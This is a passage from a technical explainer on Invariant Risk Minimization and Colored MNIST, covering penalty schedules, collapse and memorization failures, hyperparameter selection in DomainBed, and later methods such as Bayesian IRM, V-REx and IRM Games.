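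Dividing the total loss by λ after step 190 prevents a sudden jump in the gradients, which could otherwise become tens of thousands of times larger than those in Adam's running averages. The division does not change which network has the lowest total loss. It gives the penalty a weight of 1 and the ordinary loss a weight of about 0.00001, so the optimizer reduces almost only the penalty until the penalty is close to zero.

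An ERM comparison with this code should use zero for both the final penalty weight and the switching step. Setting only the final weight to zero leaves the penalty on, with a weight of 1, for the first 190 steps. This matters little in practice because the penalty is so small at that stage.

### The penalty on the two-bit task

The two-bit version of the task shows how small. Recall that the best pooled classifier has an output of 2.83 when shape and color agree and 0.636 toward the color's label when they conflict. In the environment with 80% color agreement, the clues agree on 65% of images, and there the classifier's probability is 0.944 against a true share of 0.923. On the other 35%, the figures are 0.654 and 0.571. The slope is therefore

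0.65 × 2.83 × (0.944 − 0.923) + 0.35 × 0.636 × (0.654 − 0.571) ≈ 0.039 + 0.018 ≈ 0.058

In the 90% environment, the same calculation gives −0.058. Squaring either slope gives 0.0033. The table compares this classifier with two others that have no penalty. Losses are averaged over the two environments and given in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Predictor | Ordinary loss | Squared slope | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 91,257 |
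|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pooled classifier | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 0.358 | 304 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Constant output of zero | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The shape-only predictor has a lower total than the best pooled classifier when λ exceeds (0.562 − 0.354) / 0.0033, which is about 62 when computed from unrounded values. This threshold is higher than the 19 needed against a color-only predictor because the pooled classifier also benefits from shape. When λ exceeds about 102, even the constant output has a lower total than the pooled classifier.

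A real network can learn predictors other than these three. If the shape-only predictor shifts slightly toward color, the ordinary loss falls in proportion to the shift, while the penalty grows only with its square. So for any finite λ, the best predictor still uses color a little. At λ = 91,257, the effect of color is negligible in this idealized task, changing the log-odds by less than 0.01, compared with 1.10 for shape. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, only the shape-only predictor and the constant zero have a penalty of exactly zero in both environments.

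The table also assumes unlimited data. In an environment of 25,000 images, the share of flipped labels is rarely exactly 25%, and that discrepancy alone gives the shape-only predictor an expected squared slope of about 0.000009. Multiplying this by 91,257 adds 0.83 to the predictor's total, raising it to 1.39, twice that of the constant zero output. A network can remove most of this excess with small adjustments to its outputs. The constant zero output has no excess to remove, since its slope is zero on any sample of images.

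The same noise is far worse in small batches. With 64 images per environment, the shape-only predictor has an expected squared slope of 0.0035, slightly more than the true squared slope of the color-based classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend drawing two independent batches from each environment and multiplying their slopes instead of squaring one. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so they average out of the product.

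### Collapse to a constant output

Many failed runs also end at the constant output. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, describes this collapse as its most common failure. When the penalty weight was too high, the network converged to the same output for every image, and accuracy stuck at 50% in every environment and never recovered. When the weight was too low, the network behaved like ERM, with more than 80% accuracy in training and about 10% at test.

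After many trials, the reproduction reached more than 70% training accuracy and more than 60% test accuracy, but success depended heavily on the random seed. Its programmer also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the 60% figure is optimistic.

Since the shape-only predictor has a lower total than the constant in the idealized task, the collapse needs an explanation. The trouble lies on the way from one to the other. Consider a network that uses only shape, with an output of +a for large digits and −a for small ones. Its slope in either environment is

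a × (σ(a) − 0.75)

The slope is zero at a = 0, where the output is constant, and again at a = 1.10, where the network has the right confidence. Between these values, the network is penalized for being underconfident, even though it doesn't use color. The squared slope peaks at about 0.0041 near a = 0.52. With λ at 91,257, this creates a barrier of about 370, which training must cross to improve the ordinary loss by 0.13.

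A newly initialized network usually has outputs near zero, on the wrong side of this barrier. Gradient descent moves downhill, so a large penalty pushes the outputs back toward zero whenever the network begins to learn shape. At λ = 1, the penalty is too weak to prevent this learning. Along this path, a barrier first appears at about λ = 16.

Training with ERM first makes it harder for the network's outputs to collapse to zero. Suppose the network has reached the best pooled classifier and the penalty then begins to shrink all its outputs toward zero. By the time the outputs have halved, the average squared slope has risen from 0.0033 to 0.021, so there is a barrier on the way to collapse. This explains why 190 steps of nearly ordinary training help, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will find the shape-only predictor, because a real network can change in many other ways.

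### When to raise the penalty

The reproduction raised the penalty weight gradually from zero, whereas the released code raises it in a single jump. The reproduction's programmer concluded that the shape of the schedule mattered less than starting with what was effectively ERM.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiments on when to increase the penalty weight. The paper introduced V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments. Both V-REx and IRM were very sensitive to the schedule for the penalty weight. On Colored MNIST, a sudden increase after about 100 passes through the data worked best. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though it still scored above 50%.

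In their explanation, the network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects the stable ones. If the penalty rises before the network has learned anything useful, it pushes the network toward a constant output. In their ERM runs, accuracy reached about 85% in training and 15% at test within a few passes and then appeared to stall. But accuracy on grayscale digits kept improving, so the network was still learning shape even though the training and test scores barely showed it.

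Krueger and colleagues propose raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit. They held out images in which color matched the label 85% of the time, the average for the training environments, and tracked the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on these images. Test accuracy was highest when they raised the penalty just as the gap began to grow. At that point the network has learned most of what generalizes and is starting to memorize the training images.

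The rule is attractive because it needs no images from the reversed environment. But the evidence for it is thin, because they formed the hypothesis by looking at Colored MNIST runs and say it needs testing on another task. The rule also relies on knowing that color and digit group cannot give more than 85% accuracy, or on having held-out images that reveal the gap.

If an ERM start is what matters, two separate phases can replace the schedule, with the network first trained with ERM and then trained further from those weights with a fixed, strong penalty. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) found that the results of penalty methods on Colored MNIST depended strongly on how long the ERM phase lasted.

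Their alternative is to start from a network with a richer set of features. They train repeatedly, each time preventing the network from reusing features it found before, and then train one network to represent all the features together. Training with a penalty can then select among features the network already has. Starting from these networks helped six methods on Colored MNIST. This supports the two-stage explanation, because the new starting point changes which features the network has before the penalty applies, while the penalties stay the same.

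### How memorization hides color from the penalty

Waiting too long to strengthen the penalty is also risky. The slope is the average, over images, of the network's output times its error. A network that has memorized every training label makes almost no error on any image, so its slope is close to zero in both environments, whatever features it uses.

For example, suppose a network has memorized the training labels, and its output for every training image is 10 in the direction of the label. The slope is then about −0.00045 in each environment. Squaring the slope and multiplying by 91,257 gives a penalty of only 0.02, and the ordinary loss is practically zero. The total is much lower than the shape-only predictor's 0.562, yet the network may still rely on color when it classifies new digits.

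Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that if a network is flexible enough to fit all its training data with zero loss, any such fit is a solution of both IRMv1 and the IRM principle itself. The classifier is optimal in every training environment because no classifier can do better than zero loss. A stricter test of invariance on the same training images would therefore not solve the problem.

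They also trained networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and computed the IRM penalty at each step without training on it. The penalty rose while the network learned color, then fell to zero as it memorized the images. They also recorded the share of test images whose predictions were vulnerable to a change of color. That share was still 60% to 70% at the end, when the penalty had vanished. Krueger and colleagues had earlier seen the same fall in long ERM runs, for both the IRMv1 penalty and their own.

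Adding the penalty to the training objective reduced the problem but did not remove it. In runs of IRMv1, V-REx and a third method on these smaller datasets, the penalties fell to zero while 20% to 40% of test predictions remained vulnerable to color. A penalty near zero is therefore poor evidence of invariance unless training accuracy shows that the network has not memorized its data.

### Fewer images and larger networks

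Memorization is easier with fewer images. The released network's six parameters per training image become about 61 when the training set shrinks to 5,000. Lin and colleagues kept the width at 390 and reduced the number of training images. These are their accuracies on the reversed environment, in percent, with their own method, Bayesian IRM, in the last row:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
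|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale oracle | 72.45 | 69.45 | 66.99 | 64.15 |
| ERM | 10.80 | 13.58 | 18.20 | 21.04 |
| IRMv1 | 67.45 | 58.67 | 35.60 | 26.19 |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97 | 67.02 | 66.40 | 60.01 |

The oracle loses 8 points between the largest and smallest datasets, so most digits are still learnable from 5,000 noisy examples. IRMv1 loses 41 points and ends only 5 above ERM. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, but IRMv1's drop is far larger than the 2.5-point standard deviation of the 2019 IRM result. ERM's score rises as the dataset shrinks, which is consistent with memorization interfering with its use of color.

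Part of IRMv1's decline comes from settings that suit 50,000 images better than 10,000. Lin and colleagues tried stronger weight decay to limit memorization:

| Weight decay, IRMv1 on 10,000 images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| 0.001 | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| 0.01 | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| 0.1 | 50.47% | 50.44% |

Without weight decay, training accuracy is ten points above the 85% that can be reached from color and digit group, which clearly indicates memorization. With the strongest weight decay, training and test accuracy are both at chance, so the network has learned essentially nothing. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.001 to 0.01 improves test accuracy by 14 points, but only to about 50%. Early stopping at that setting adds only one more point, so the best result for IRMv1 with weight decay and early stopping alone is 50.69%, compared with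 the oracle's 67%.

Comparing training and test accuracy helps tell these failures apart. If both are near 50%, this suggests collapse. High training accuracy and low test accuracy mean that the network still relies on color, and memorization is likely if training accuracy is well above 85%. Test accuracy clearly above training accuracy suggests a less obvious failure, in which the network uses color backwards. Krueger and colleagues did not count such runs as successes in their hyperparameter search, even when test accuracy was above chance.

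Network size has a similar effect. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) varied the width of the hidden layers from 64 to 640 units with all 50,000 images. ERM and the oracle improved steadily as the network grew. IRM's training accuracy also rose, but its test accuracy began to fall beyond a width of 160. The released code uses a width of 390, which is past that point, so a bigger network is not a safe default for this task.

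### Bayesian IRM

Bayesian IRM changes what the penalty measures. It divides the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. IRMv1 tests a single classifier in each environment, and a few memorized details can make that classifier look optimal. Lin and colleagues instead estimate a posterior, a distribution over classifiers that gives more weight to those that fit the data well.

For a given set of features, the method estimates one posterior over classifiers from the pooled data and another from each environment. It then draws classifiers from the pooled posterior and from each environment's posterior, and compares how well they predict that environment's labels. The penalty is how much better the environment's own classifiers do. If the features contain only shape, the posteriors should nearly coincide and the penalty should be near zero. If the features contain color, the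 penalty is larger, because classifiers fitted to one environment can use how often color agrees with the label there.

Estimating every posterior from scratch at each step would be slow, so the method approximates each environment's posterior by taking one gradient step from the pooled one. It also uses the same random numbers to draw both sets of classifiers, so most of the sampling noise cancels when it compares them. Training on Colored MNIST takes about 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1, but testing requires no extra computation.

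On 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM scored 66.67% in training and 66.40% at test, with the test score within 0.6 points of the oracle's. One would expect such similar training and test scores from a network that ignores color and has not memorized its data. The share of test predictions vulnerable to color fell toward zero along with the penalty.

Bayesian IRM was less sensitive to network size too. When Lin and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units, again with 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM's test accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.5%, while V-REx's fell from 55.2% to 32.4%.

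The theory behind the method is less complete than these results. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty approaches zero when the features contain no color and the amount of data grows without limit, so the method does not punish good features. The proof does not rule out a network that keeps the new penalty low by memorizing the training data. The evidence that the method resists memorization is therefore experimental, and at 5,000 images the method was 4 points below the oracle.

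### Sparse IRM

Sparse IRM leaves the penalty unchanged and limits the network instead, by attaching an on-off switch to each parameter of the feature extractor and capping how many can be on. Zhou and colleagues make the switches random during training and learn the probability that each is on, so gradient descent can adjust these probabilities along with the parameters. The limit applies from the first training step.

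This method keeps the network small throughout training, while an earlier approach trains a full network and then removes parameters. By the end of full training, the network may have memorized the data without learning much about shape, and removing parameters cannot correct that. A network that is small from the start has less capacity to memorize details, so it has to learn features that work for many images.

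Zhou and colleagues support this with a linear model that has more input features than training examples. Some features are invariant, some are spurious and many are pure noise. The model can reach zero loss and zero penalty by using every feature, or even without the invariant ones if there are enough spurious and noise features. They prove that, under certain conditions, limiting the number of features makes selecting the invariant ones preferable again.

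Their explanation is that a small network has no room for all the spurious and noise features, which greatly outnumber the invariant ones. In Colored MNIST, this explains reduced memorization better than it explains why the network would ignore color. Color is a single, very simple feature that even a tiny network can represent, so sparsity alone would not exclude it. More plausibly, sparsity prevents the memorization that would hide color, and the IRM penalty then excludes color.

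Zhou and colleagues report that, across their experiments, their method improves accuracy by up to 29% over the best earlier methods. On colored digits, with varying network widths and dataset sizes, they report that it beats ordinary IRM and the method that removes parameters after training by up to 40%. Both figures are maxima, so they describe the settings in which the competing methods overfit badly.

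## Choosing hyperparameters without the test environment

Hyperparameters are the settings an experimenter fixes before training, such as the penalty weight λ and the step at which it rises. Researchers usually choose them by training with several combinations and keeping the one that scores best on held-out images. On Colored MNIST, the outcome depends almost entirely on where those images come from. In a 2020 comparison, IRM scored 10% in the reversed environment when researchers picked its hyperparameters using held-out training data, and 65% when they used images from the reversed environment.

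### Where IRM's settings came from

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) does not explain how its Colored MNIST hyperparameters were chosen. For its other experiment, on synthetic numerical data, it reports using one of three training environments to choose λ.

Later papers partly explain how the settings were chosen. *Fishr* attributes them to a random search over 50 trials in its appendix, but its main text calls the search for the penalty schedule a grid search. The unrounded values fit a random search better than a grid. The inventors of V-REx also describe the original search as random. None of these accounts states which accuracy the search was meant to maximize.

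There is strong but indirect evidence that IRM's hyperparameters were chosen by accuracy in the reversed environment. The released code sets no images aside for validation, so it can measure accuracy on new data only with the reversed images. The chosen settings give a training accuracy of 70.8%, against 87.4% for ERM, so a search for high training accuracy would have rejected them. The V-REx paper, which reused IRM's settings unchanged, crosses out results in its own table because they came from tuning on the test set, and this most naturally refers to the reused settings. IRM's inventors could have used an unreported measure of invariance instead, but nothing in the IRM paper suggests it.

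Averaging over ten runs removes most of the luck in picking the best of 50 trials, but the result still benefits from the knowledge that a very strong penalty helps, which the training environments alone would not have shown.

### Three selection rules in DomainBed

A year later, two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), complained in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that some papers in the field don't describe how they chose hyperparameters, so those choices may have relied on the test data. The paper introduced DomainBed, which runs every method under the same conditions. The figures below come from the paper's first version, of July 2020; the published version of 2021 differs slightly.

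Each Colored MNIST environment takes a turn as the test environment, while the other two serve for training. For each method and test environment, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. It splits every environment 80/20, using the larger part for training or final evaluation and the smaller part for selection. There are three ways to choose among the 20 combinations:

- **Training-environment selection** pools the held-out images from the training environments and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. The rule assumes that test images resemble training images.
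- **Leave-one-environment-out selection** trains one model for each training environment, leaving that environment out and then testing on it. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy and retrains with them on all the training environments. The rule assumes that training and test environments are draws from a common source.
- **Test-environment selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. Each method gets 20 looks at these images, one per combination, and only after training has finished, so nobody can use them to decide when to stop.

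Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. The standard errors therefore include luck in the search, which papers often leave out. These are the accuracies in the reversed environment, in percent:

| Method | Difference from ERM | Training-environment selection | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
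| ERM | None | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 30.0 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | Adds the invariance penalty | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.2 ± 0.1 | 37.4 ± 1.9 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from different environments | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 28.8 ± 0.5 |
| MLDG | Rehearses generalizing from one environment to another | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 0.1 | 30.4 ± 0.5 |
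| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features | 10.1 ± 0.1 | 18.1 ± 6.8 | 29.4 ± 1.3 |
| MMD | Matches the distribution of features | 10.5 ± 0.2 | 22.8 ± 10.5 | 50.2 ± 0.3 |
| DANN | Matches the distribution of features with an adversarial network | 10.0 ± 0.2 | 10.2 ± 0.0 | 29.3 ± 1.2 |
| C-DANN | Does the same separately for each label | 10.4 ± 0.3 | 11.8 ± 1.1 | 40.5 ± 3.8 |

Under training-environment selection, all nine methods score what a color-only classifier would. The two higher scores in the next column, for CORAL and MMD, have standard errors so large that each probably came from one unusual repetition out of three.

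When hyperparameters are chosen using the test environment, only IRM clearly beats guessing. MMD scores 50.2%, which is what a network with a constant output would score. Such a network beats one that follows color, so choosing by test accuracy can pick a run that has collapsed to a constant output. IRM's inventors thought that methods like C-DANN could in principle solve the task. C-DANN does better than DANN but stays below 50%, at least with 20 random trials.

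Choosing hyperparameters on the test environment raises ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 30.0% without any change to the training method. IRM's 65.2% should therefore be compared with 30.0%, not 10.0%. The 2019 comparison of IRM's 67% with ERM's 17% probably overstates IRM's advantage for the same reason, unless ERM's settings were tuned in a similar way.

### Why the first two rules fail

Consider again a model that reads digits perfectly and follows shape in a fraction a of the images where shape and color conflict. In an environment where color agrees with the label at rate c, its expected accuracy is

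(1 − a) × c + 0.75 × a

As a model follows shape more often, its validation accuracy changes at a rate of 0.75 − c, where c is the rate at which color agrees with the label in the validation set. If c is above 75%, accuracy falls as the model relies more on shape. Every validation set made from the training environments has a c of at least 80%, so ranking models by validation accuracy wrongly places those that rely more on color above those that rely more on shape.

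IRM's 10.1% is therefore weak evidence of what its penalty can do. Some of the 20 random combinations apply the penalty too weakly or too late to matter, so they behave like ERM. Those runs have the highest validation accuracy, so the rule selects them. A larger search would not help, since it would only produce more such runs.

Holding out one training environment for validation still favors color over shape when the reversed environment is the test. A color-only model trained on the 80% environment scores 90% on the other, and one trained on the 90% environment scores 80%. The average is 85%, as before, compared with 75% for shape. This rule also puts IRM at a particular disadvantage, because it tries each hyperparameter combination on a single training environment, and IRM's penalty needs at least two to pick up differences between them.

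### How the average hides the result

DomainBed's main table gives one number per dataset, the average over all choices of test environment. For Colored MNIST under training-environment selection, that number is 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM, so both seem to do slightly better than guessing. Neither scored anywhere near 52% in any environment:

| Selection rule and method | Test on 90% agreement | Test on 80% agreement | Test on reversed | Average |
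|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment, ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-environment, IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-out, ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-out, IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-environment, ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test-environment, IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The other two test environments are easy because the training data then includes the reversed environment. When the 90% environment is the test, the training environments have agreement rates of 80% and 10%, so color matches the label in 45% of the pooled images. When the 80% environment is the test, color matches the label in 50% of them. Color therefore predicts the label barely or not at all in the pooled data, and ERM learns shape on its own.

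The leave-one-out rule fails even here. When the training environments are the 90% one and the reversed one, a model trained on either learns a color rule that is right only 10% of the time on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule favors settings or early checkpoints that produce an untrained or collapsed network. This probably explains the scores between 46% and 50%.

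Averaging also shrinks IRM's lead over ERM. Under test-environment selection, IRM leads by 35 points in the reversed environment but by only 12 in the Colored MNIST average. That lead adds less than two points to IRM's average across DomainBed's seven datasets, and IRM loses most of that on the other six. The 35-point lead is therefore consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion that no method beats ERM's overall average by more than one point.

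When a paper reports only the Colored MNIST average, readers can still roughly estimate the reversed score. If the two easy environments each give about 73%, the reversed score is three times the average, minus 146. *Fishr* reproduces the later DomainBed averages under test-environment selection, 57.8% for ERM and 67.7% for IRM, which correspond to reversed scores of about 27% and 57%. The estimate doesn't work for leave-one-out scores, because the other two environments are no longer near 73%.

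### Whether test-environment selection is acceptable

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is part of learning, and at least as hard as fitting the model. Every way of choosing them relies on an assumption about how test data relate to training data, and the field's purpose is to find good assumptions. They therefore regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete. By this standard, the headline result from 2019 is not a fair measure of how IRM performs in an unknown environment. Someone with only the two training environments would have no reason to prefer a network with 71% accuracy to one with 87%.

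A method may find the right solution before anyone knows how to recognize it. Selecting hyperparameters on the test environment separates the problem of finding a solution from the problem of recognizing one. With 20 trials each, ERM reaches 30% accuracy and IRM reaches 65%, so the penalty makes it possible to reach a solution that ordinary training does not find. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept such results as stepping-stones, provided that researchers label them clearly, limit access to the test environment, and compare them only with baselines that had the same access. They still don't consider the procedure a valid benchmark, because its scores can be too high, since it uses test data, or too low, since 20 trials may miss the best settings.

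The limit on access is necessary because a researcher could otherwise train on the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another safeguard, which is to add random noise to each test accuracy before the experimenter sees it. This idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what a published statistic reveals about the underlying data.

Both safeguards work better against memorizing test images than against the problem specific to Colored MNIST. The training data don't show that color stops being a reliable predictor of the label in the test environment, but a single comparison between an ERM-like run and a strongly penalized one reveals it, because their test scores differ by tens of points. Twenty looks at the test scores are more than enough for this comparison, and a little noise would not hide the difference.

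The stepping-stone argument seems right but limited. The 65% accuracy is good evidence that the IRM penalty can make a network rely less on color, but it does little to show that anyone could have obtained that network without knowing that the color correlation reverses in the test environment.

### Rules that use only the training environments

The failure of the first two rules comes from ranking models by accuracy alone. Several proposals use other information from the training environments.

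The inventors of V-REx suggest raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit. This determines only the training step at which the penalty goes up, so the experimenter still has to choose λ by some other means. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) write in *SAND-mask* that there is no robust theoretical or empirical rationale for finding that step without a representative test set.

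Their own method, SAND-mask, has no switching step. For each parameter, it compares the gradients from the different environments and scales the update according to how well they agree in direction and size. *Fishr* reports a Colored MNIST average of 62.3% for SAND-mask, which corresponds to about 41% in the reversed environment by the estimate above. This result still depends on using the test environment to select the remaining hyperparameters.

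Another option is to validate with the full training objective, including the penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier paper that proposed this for a different method. It cannot be used to choose λ for IRM, because the lowest achievable value of loss plus λ times penalty never decreases as λ increases. Comparing these totals would therefore favor λ = 0, which is ERM.

*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by fixing the weight in the validation score separately from the training penalty. The paper first proves that lowering the classification error can force the features to differ more between environments. In Colored MNIST, for example, switching from shape to color lowers the training error but makes the link between features and label unstable.

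Lyu and colleagues' rule minimizes 0.8 times the validation loss plus 0.2 times a measure of how much the features differ between the training environments. To avoid extremes, they restrict it to checkpoints whose validation loss lies between the 5th and 50th percentiles for their run. They tested the rule on 12 methods in DomainBed with 20 random trials each. In the reversed environment, it led to a better model than training-environment selection for nine of the 12 methods, but the gains were small. IRM's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 10.9%, and V-REx had the largest improvement, from 10.2% to 15.6%. The average over all 12 methods rose from 10.2% to 11.4%. The results don't include a measure of spread between runs.

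The choice of measure explains much of this. The proof concerns the joint distribution of features and labels, but the rule compares only the features, which look the same in both training environments even for a network that uses only color. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not be the best choice and call finding a better one an open problem.

Replacing the term weighted 0.2 with the IRM penalty would make the rule sensitive to color, but the penalty would have only a quarter of the ordinary loss's weight, whereas the two-bit task requires about 62 times the loss's weight. Any rule that adds the two terms has to set their relative weight, which is the same problem as choosing λ. The penalty would also have to be computed on held-out images, because Lin and colleagues showed that it can vanish on training images that the network has memorized.

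A rule can also treat invariance as a requirement instead of adding it to the loss. For example, an experimenter could consider only models with equal accuracy in both training environments and choose the most accurate of them. By the formula above, the two accuracies differ by 10 × (1 − a) points, which is 10 for a color-only model and zero for a shape-only one. A model with constant output also meets this requirement, but it isn't chosen because it is less accurate than the shape-only model.

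Sampling error limits how well this rule could work. With 5,000 held-out images per environment, chance alone often shifts the difference in accuracy between them by nearly a point, so the rule would have to allow a gap of perhaps 1.7 points. The most accurate model within that limit would still follow color in about 17% of conflicts and score about 64% in the reversed environment, assuming it read digits perfectly. These figures are calculated for ideal models, not measured in experiments, but they suggest that the two training environments contain enough information to select a reasonable model, as long as the label noise is the same in both. If one environment had noisier labels, a shape-only model would be less accurate there, and the rule would reject it.

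### Borrowing information from elsewhere

The V-REx paper also suggests choosing hyperparameters on a different dataset and reusing them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that the success of this approach depends on how closely the datasets are related, and they did not include it among DomainBed's three rules. For Colored MNIST, the obvious candidate is the same task with pictures of clothing. If color also reverses at test time there, tuning will favor a strong penalty, but only because the experimenter chose a second task with the same reversal. On a dataset without a reversal, the best penalty might be weak or zero.

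*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests a separate validation environment instead, which would not need to resemble the reversed one. If color agrees with the label less than 75% of the time in that environment, then by the formula, validation accuracy rises as a model relies more on shape. At 50% agreement, for instance, accuracy rises steadily from 50% for a color-only model to 75% for a shape-only one.

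But anyone who had this third environment could also train on it. If the environments were equal in size, color would match the label in (80 + 90 + 50) / 3 ≈ 73% of the pooled images, slightly less often than shape does. The best classifier for the pooled data would then follow shape. ERM could in principle solve the task, so the data that would make selection easy would also remove most of the need for IRM.

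Even when researchers use test data, a single environment is a weak basis for choosing a model. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation* (2023) warns that badly chosen evaluation environments can make a model seem invariant when it isn't, and recommends testing in a varied set of environments. For example, a model that uses color backwards beats a shape-only model in the reversed environment, but it would score only 50% where color and label are unrelated and 10% where they agree 90% of the time.

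## How later methods score on the same task

Researchers have tried several replacements for the IRM penalty on the standard recipe. The highest score among those compared here, from 2021, is 70.4% in the reversed environment. In the same setup, IRM scored 66.9% and the grayscale oracle 73.0%, so the newer method closes more than half the gap between them. Most of the replacements compare the two training environments directly, by their losses, their gradients or the effect of a training step.

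### V-REx: equal risks

V-REx, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* in 2020, minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

The first term is the ordinary loss, summed over the m training environments. The second is the variance of the risks across environments, multiplied by a weight β that the experimenter chooses. V-REx is the same as ERM when β is zero, and a very large β forces the risks to be nearly equal.

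Requiring equal error rates in the two training environments rules out a classifier that uses only color, because it misclassifies 20% of the images in one and 10% in the other. A classifier that uses only shape makes more errors in each environment, but it meets the requirement because its error rate is 25% in both.

Training uses the logarithmic loss instead of error counts, but the pattern is the same on the two-bit task:

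| Predictor | Risk at 80% agreement | Risk at 90% agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.0075 |
| Best pooled classifier | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.0047 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Constant output of zero | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Like IRM, V-REx needs a large penalty weight β on this task. Its objective is lower for the shape-only predictor than for the color-only one only when β exceeds about 37, and lower than for the best pooled classifier only when β exceeds about 89.

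A predictor with equal risks in the two training environments also has that risk at test, because the reversed test environment is a weighted combination of the training environments, with weights 8 and −7. If both training risks are 0.562, the test risk is 8 × 0.562 − 7 × 0.562 = 0.562. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, only those that ignore color have equal risks in the two training environments.

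In this idealized task, V-REx also avoids the barrier that can trap IRMv1 training at a constant output. IRMv1 creates that barrier by penalizing a network that uses only shape but is underconfident. The same network has equal risks in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero. In practice, V-REx can still collapse to a constant output if the penalty rises too early, perhaps partly because of sampling noise. With a penalty weight of 91,257, the noise adds about 0.41 to the shape-only predictor's objective, which is half of what it adds under IRMv1 but more than the 0.13 per environment that the predictor gains over a constant output.

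Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx with IRM's settings, changing only the penalty. V-REx scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the reversed environment, where its standard deviation was 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 for IRM. The settings had been tuned for IRM rather than V-REx, but they still reflect whatever IRM's inventors learned from the test environment.

The same paper also tested MM-REx, which minimizes the worst risk over weighted combinations of the training environments. The weights must sum to one but can be negative, down to a chosen limit. Without negative weights, MM-REx is the worst-case training that cannot solve Colored MNIST, and it scored 22.3%. A limit of −7 is just low enough to include the reversed environment, which has weights of 8 and −7. It also allows a combination with a color agreement rate of 160%, which no real dataset could have.

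With two environments, MM-REx amounts to penalizing the absolute difference between their risks, while V-REx penalizes the squared difference. MM-REx scored 66.1%, slightly below IRM. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the squared difference makes training more stable because its gradient shrinks smoothly as the risks become equal.

### IRM Games: environments as players

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each training environment its own classifier and averages the classifiers' outputs to make predictions. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each time lowering the averaged predictor's loss in that classifier's environment. The process reaches a Nash equilibrium if changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the loss in its environment.

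The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers, the predictors at these equilibria are exactly the ones that satisfy the IRM principle. If the best weight on color differs between environments, they cannot reach an equilibrium that uses color. On the two-bit task, the best weight on shape is 1.10 in both environments, but the best weight on color is 1.39 at 80% agreement and 2.20 at 90%. The 80% environment's turn lowers the average weight on color to 1.39, the 90% environment's turn raises it back to 2.20, and their individual classifiers move farther apart each time.

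The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the invariant predictor. In one version of the method, F-IRM, the classifiers receive the whole image, including its color. The best classifier then differs between the environments, so the two-bit task has no equilibrium. The other version, V-IRM, also trains a shared representation, which could in principle discard color.

Ahuja and colleagues did observe oscillations, which they analyze in detail for the clothing version of the task. There, the averaged model alternated between about 88% training accuracy, when its predictions followed color closely, and about 75%, when they barely did. The two-bit calculation predicts oscillation but not the 75% state, because a color weight of 1.39 still outweighs shape. That state must therefore depend on how real networks learn, which the equilibrium theorem does not explain.

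They stopped training when the oscillations were stable and training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule uses only training data, but it makes sense only to someone who already expects the better model to have lower training accuracy.

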